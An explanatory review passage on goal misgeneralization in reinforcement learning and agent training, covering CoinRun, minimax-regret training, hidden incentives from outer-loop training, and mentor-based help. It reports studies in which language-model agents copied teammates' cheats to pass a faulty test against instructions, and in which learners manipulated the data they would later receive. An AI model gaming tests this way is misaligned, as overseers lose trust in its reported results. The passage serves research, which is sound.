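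Most of the evidence comes from agents that were trained on varied tasks but not meta-trained. This matters because a meta-trained agent might correct its mistakes, while an agent without memory would repeat them every time. If a meta-trained agent went to the wrong place and received no reward, it could look elsewhere in the next episode, provided its training tasks had taught it that the goal can move.

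### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. The agents had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but running to the right had earned the same reward in training.

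The training levels already varied in layout, but this didn't prevent the failure because the coin never moved. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with the coin placed throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach it anywhere in the level. None of these agents was meta-trained.

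This remedy works only if the designers realise that the coin's position matters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when two goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent with the wrong one. The paper mainly applies this result to honesty. An agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will conclude instead of learning to tell the truth, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. The difference would show only once the evaluator got something wrong.

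### Average return and worst-case regret

Designers might not have to find the important variations themselves if training could do it for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed a training objective that does this. The *regret* of a policy π in level *c* is how much less it earns than the best policy for that level:

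$$\text{regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi', c) - G(\pi, c)$$

Here G(π, c) is the policy's expected return in the level. Standard training maximises average return over the training levels. *Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest in the levels where it does worst:

$$\min_\pi \max_c \; \text{regret}(\pi, c)$$

Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99.9% of training levels. Finding the cheese earns 1, and there is no discounting. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.999 on average, 0.001 less than a mouse that finds the cheese every time. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may well produce the corner-seeking mouse. But that mouse has a worst-case regret of 1, because it earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. Training that came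 within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret would rule it out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved general versions of both halves of this argument. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the misleading goal there at the expense of the intended one. If distinguishing levels make up no more of the training distribution than the optimiser's margin of error, a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal on average return. A policy that is nearly optimal on minimax regret must earn nearly the best possible return on any mixture of the levels, however common the distinguishing ones become after training.

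The first theorem shows that training on average return can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but not that it will. The second assumes that training can include the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The assumption about the reward is demanding because such levels are rare, and designers are most likely to have specified the reward badly in rare situations.

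The basic guarantee also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. In meta-RL the task is partly hidden, so the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. In the two-armed bandit, for example, every agent has an expected regret of 0.4 on its first pull, so this regret is not evidence that an agent has the wrong goal.

### Where minimax regret worked and where it failed

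Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The last column shows roughly what share agents trained on average return needed to learn the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Misleading goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
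| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods use an *adversary*, a program that estimates the agent's regret in each level and repeatedly trains the agent on the levels where regret is highest. PLR can only repeat levels it has drawn from the training distribution, while ACCEL also makes small edits to them. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the intended goal in the corner game, but agents trained on average return did not. The best version combined ACCEL with exact calculations of regret and did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

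The weaker versions failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because an adversary cannot repeat a level it has never sampled. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

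Estimating regret caused a different failure in the keys-and-chests game. Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve every level, which is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has only ever opened one. Its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2, so the adversary drops a level that the agent still needs to practise. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than average-return training.

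These agents also trained on varied levels without meta-training. Designers of meta-RL agents could use a similar adversary, since AdA's curriculum already chose tasks according to the agent's current ability. That curriculum was meant to improve learning, though, not to test which goals the agent acquired.

### Goals learned in sequence

The agents discussed so far each had one training objective, but developers often train a system in several stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how earlier goals affect later behaviour. Agents learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and some then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

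The agents' preferences were fairly consistent in these unfamiliar mazes. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on an agent's choices. For about 90% of the pairs held back from the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have.

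If both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it and left the agent with a weaker preference for the new goal's other feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model called *latent policy gradients*, which gives each colour and shape a value. An object's value *v* is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal moves its value towards a target v*, and in the simplest version the goal's features share the change equally.

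Suppose v* is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. The old goal, the red cross, is now worth 5, and the new one only 4. The model turns this difference into a probability:

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5-4)}} \approx 0.73$$

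So the agent would usually choose the red cross, although it trained on the red ring last. If the stages came in the opposite order, it would prefer the ring. In the full model, the agent can also learn some features faster than others and confuse one feature with another.

After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. Its predictions were better than those of a version that used only the last stage. A version that included both stages but not their order did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

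An observer who wants to predict an agent's goals should therefore look at its whole training history, not just the latest reward. The study used one type of network, one learning algorithm, at most two training stages and no meta-training. It is too early to apply the model's numbers to a language model, which goes through several quite different kinds of training.

### An outer loop can change the incentives

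Changing the training method can change what an agent learns to do, even if the reward stays the same. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose outputs affect the data they receive later. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

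Their simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with an average of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² in state *s* = 1 and zero in state *s* = 0. Adding the expected squared errors of the predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ gives

$$L_t = s_t \sigma^2 + \hat{y}_1^2 + 1 + \hat{y}_2^2$$

The next state is 0 if ŷ₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The learner can therefore make y₁ perfectly predictable by giving a worse prediction of y₂.

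Let σ² be 1. A learner that predicts zero for both numbers has an expected error of 2 at every step. If it changes ŷ₂ to 0.51, its error rises to 2.26 on the first step because 0.51² is about 0.26. From the next step onwards, y₁ has no variance, so the error is 1.26. The manipulation reduces total error in the long run, although it makes the current prediction worse.

Ordinary gradient descent does not exploit this opportunity, because it reduces the current error, which pushes ŷ₂ towards zero, without calculating how ŷ₂ affects the next state. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner whose ŷ₂ is already above 0.5 has an easier problem, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. With large populations, learners often ended up manipulating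 the next state, even though their predictions were scored the same way as before.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to consider only its immediate reward and defect. Cooperating therefore counts as failure here, though it is usually the desirable choice in this game. Agents without an outer loop learned to defect, but agents trained with population-based training and a large population often learned to cooperate.

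The cooperation arises partly because an outer loop can select for results over a longer period. But population-based training also produced cooperation when it compared agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so cooperation is correlated with good rewards. The same correlation led Q-learning, which had no outer loop, to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs with a particular starting setup. An outer loop can therefore reveal a hidden incentive, but removing the loop doesn't guarantee that the incentive will stay hidden.

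### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its next situation, another learner benefits. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop. It was less effective with small populations and frequent selection. With ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

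Context swapping failed in a simulated news service where recommending an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the service diverged, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in another.

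These experiments used a form of meta-learning with an outer loop on a single task, whereas RL² and LaMer train across multiple tasks. The concern may still apply to those two methods, because both are designed to give early actions credit for later success. In LaMer, the task resets between attempts, so the agent carries forward only information. If a user's opinions or a set of files persisted between attempts, the same credit could reward the agent for changing them.

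Context swapping would need care in this setting. If it moved a bandit agent to a machine with a different good arm after every pull, exploration would be useless. The environments the agent moves between would have to share a hidden task, so that it could still use what it had learned but not benefit from having changed its surroundings. Krueger and colleagues did not test this.

### Cheating that spreads through context

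An agent's behaviour can also change after training, without further changes to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specifically to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

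Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which marked each one as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

That comparison probably overstates the effect somewhat. The cheats came from the teams themselves, so agents may have been more likely to see one on problems where cheating was easy. In other experiments, Vaid avoided this by planting cheats in the record. The table shows how often agents then cheated.

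| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view looks surprisingly high compared with 7% for agents working alone. The difference seems to come from one sentence telling agents that submissions passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with no record to copy from, 44% of them cheated.

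Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so such copying isn't inevitable. However, the ranking of models may depend on the test. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The agents' goals may not have changed. An agent might have aimed all along to submit whatever would be accepted, then learned from the record what that was. Vaid found some evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may be why many copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then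 saw them still cheated.

### Limiting the spread

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, and 82% did when it marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then.

Starting with a fresh context also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. This suggests that most of the increase depended on the conversation itself.

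Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see code from six neighbours, and put one cheating agent in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so cheating did not always continue from one problem to the next.

The experiments covered one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. Still, they show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will break a rule in a team. The agents adapted in context, but outsiders don't know whether the commercial models' developers had trained them over linked attempts, so the results cannot show whether meta-RL makes such changes more likely.

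### Meta-training for caution

Another approach is to train agents to be careful when they are uncertain. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* with meta-trained agents that adapt through memory. The paper distinguishes *risk*, where the agent knows the probabilities, from *ambiguity*, where it does not. A Bayes-optimal agent considers only expected return, so it is indifferent between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1.

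To make an agent sensitive to risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues change how the training environment responds. If an outcome *o* normally has probability T(o) and the agent gives it a value of V(o), its new probability is

$$\rho(o) = \frac{T(o)\, e^{\beta V(o)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A negative β makes outcomes that the agent values less likely. An agent trained in this environment values a choice at approximately

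$$\text{mean} + \beta \times \text{variance}$$

With β at −0.5, the chance of winning the even bet falls from 50% to about 27%, and its expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.46. The approximate formula gives −0.5. Either way, the agent learns to prefer the certain payoff. Predicting this agent requires knowing about the altered odds, because a calculation based on the real odds would make it seem indifferent.

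To handle ambiguity, they first train several agents on familiar tasks. These agents should agree about familiar situations but often disagree about new ones. A top-level policy then learns how to act on the agents' value estimates, using both familiar tasks and some ambiguous ones. Because its only input is these estimates, it can respond to disagreement in new situations. The policy becomes cautious if disagreement usually came with low rewards in training, and bold if it usually came with high rewards.

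Grau-Moya and colleagues report that both methods worked on basic decision problems. This is the most direct evidence here about controlling a meta-trained agent, but it concerns the agent's attitude to uncertainty rather than its goal. Disagreement within a group of agents is useful only if they learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents consistently ran to the right even when they started from different random weights, so a group of such agents might all confidently agree on the wrong goal.

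### Asking a mentor

An uncertain agent could also hand control to someone who knows the intended goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. It paired an ordinary agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end with a mentor, a second agent trained with coins in random places. The ordinary agent asked for help whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold, and the mentor then chose the next action.

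Help improved performance even when the agent rarely asked for it. But when the agent used uncertainty about its next action to decide when to ask, it usually asked too late. It ran confidently past the coin and asked for help only after reaching the wall at the far right. Asking at random times worked significantly better, probably because it brought in the mentor before the agent made its mistake.

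Trinh and colleagues also tried using a detector of unusual observations to decide when the agent should ask for help. When the detector used the agent's internal representation of the game, it did about as well as asking at random. To see how much the timing could improve, they trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than random asking, but they learned different strategies. The policy that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible, and tended to ask near ledges instead.

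This suggests that the agent's internal representation left out the coin altogether. The agent had never needed to recognise the coin to earn reward, so it had no internal signal that the coin was in the wrong place. Monitoring the raw observations separately might still detect the change, but the coin is only a few pixels, and the anomaly detector applied to the raw image did little better than the agent's own uncertainty.

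*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a benchmark covering several kinds of environment, in which the agent has to learn when to hand over control without meeting the expert during training. Another possibility is to include a mentor in the meta-training tasks and subtract a little reward each time the agent asks for help. Asking would then resemble pulling the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit, because the agent would give up some reward to find out what to do. However, it would learn to ask only about things that had varied in training. If the coin had always been at the right-hand end, the agent would have no reason to ask where the coin was.
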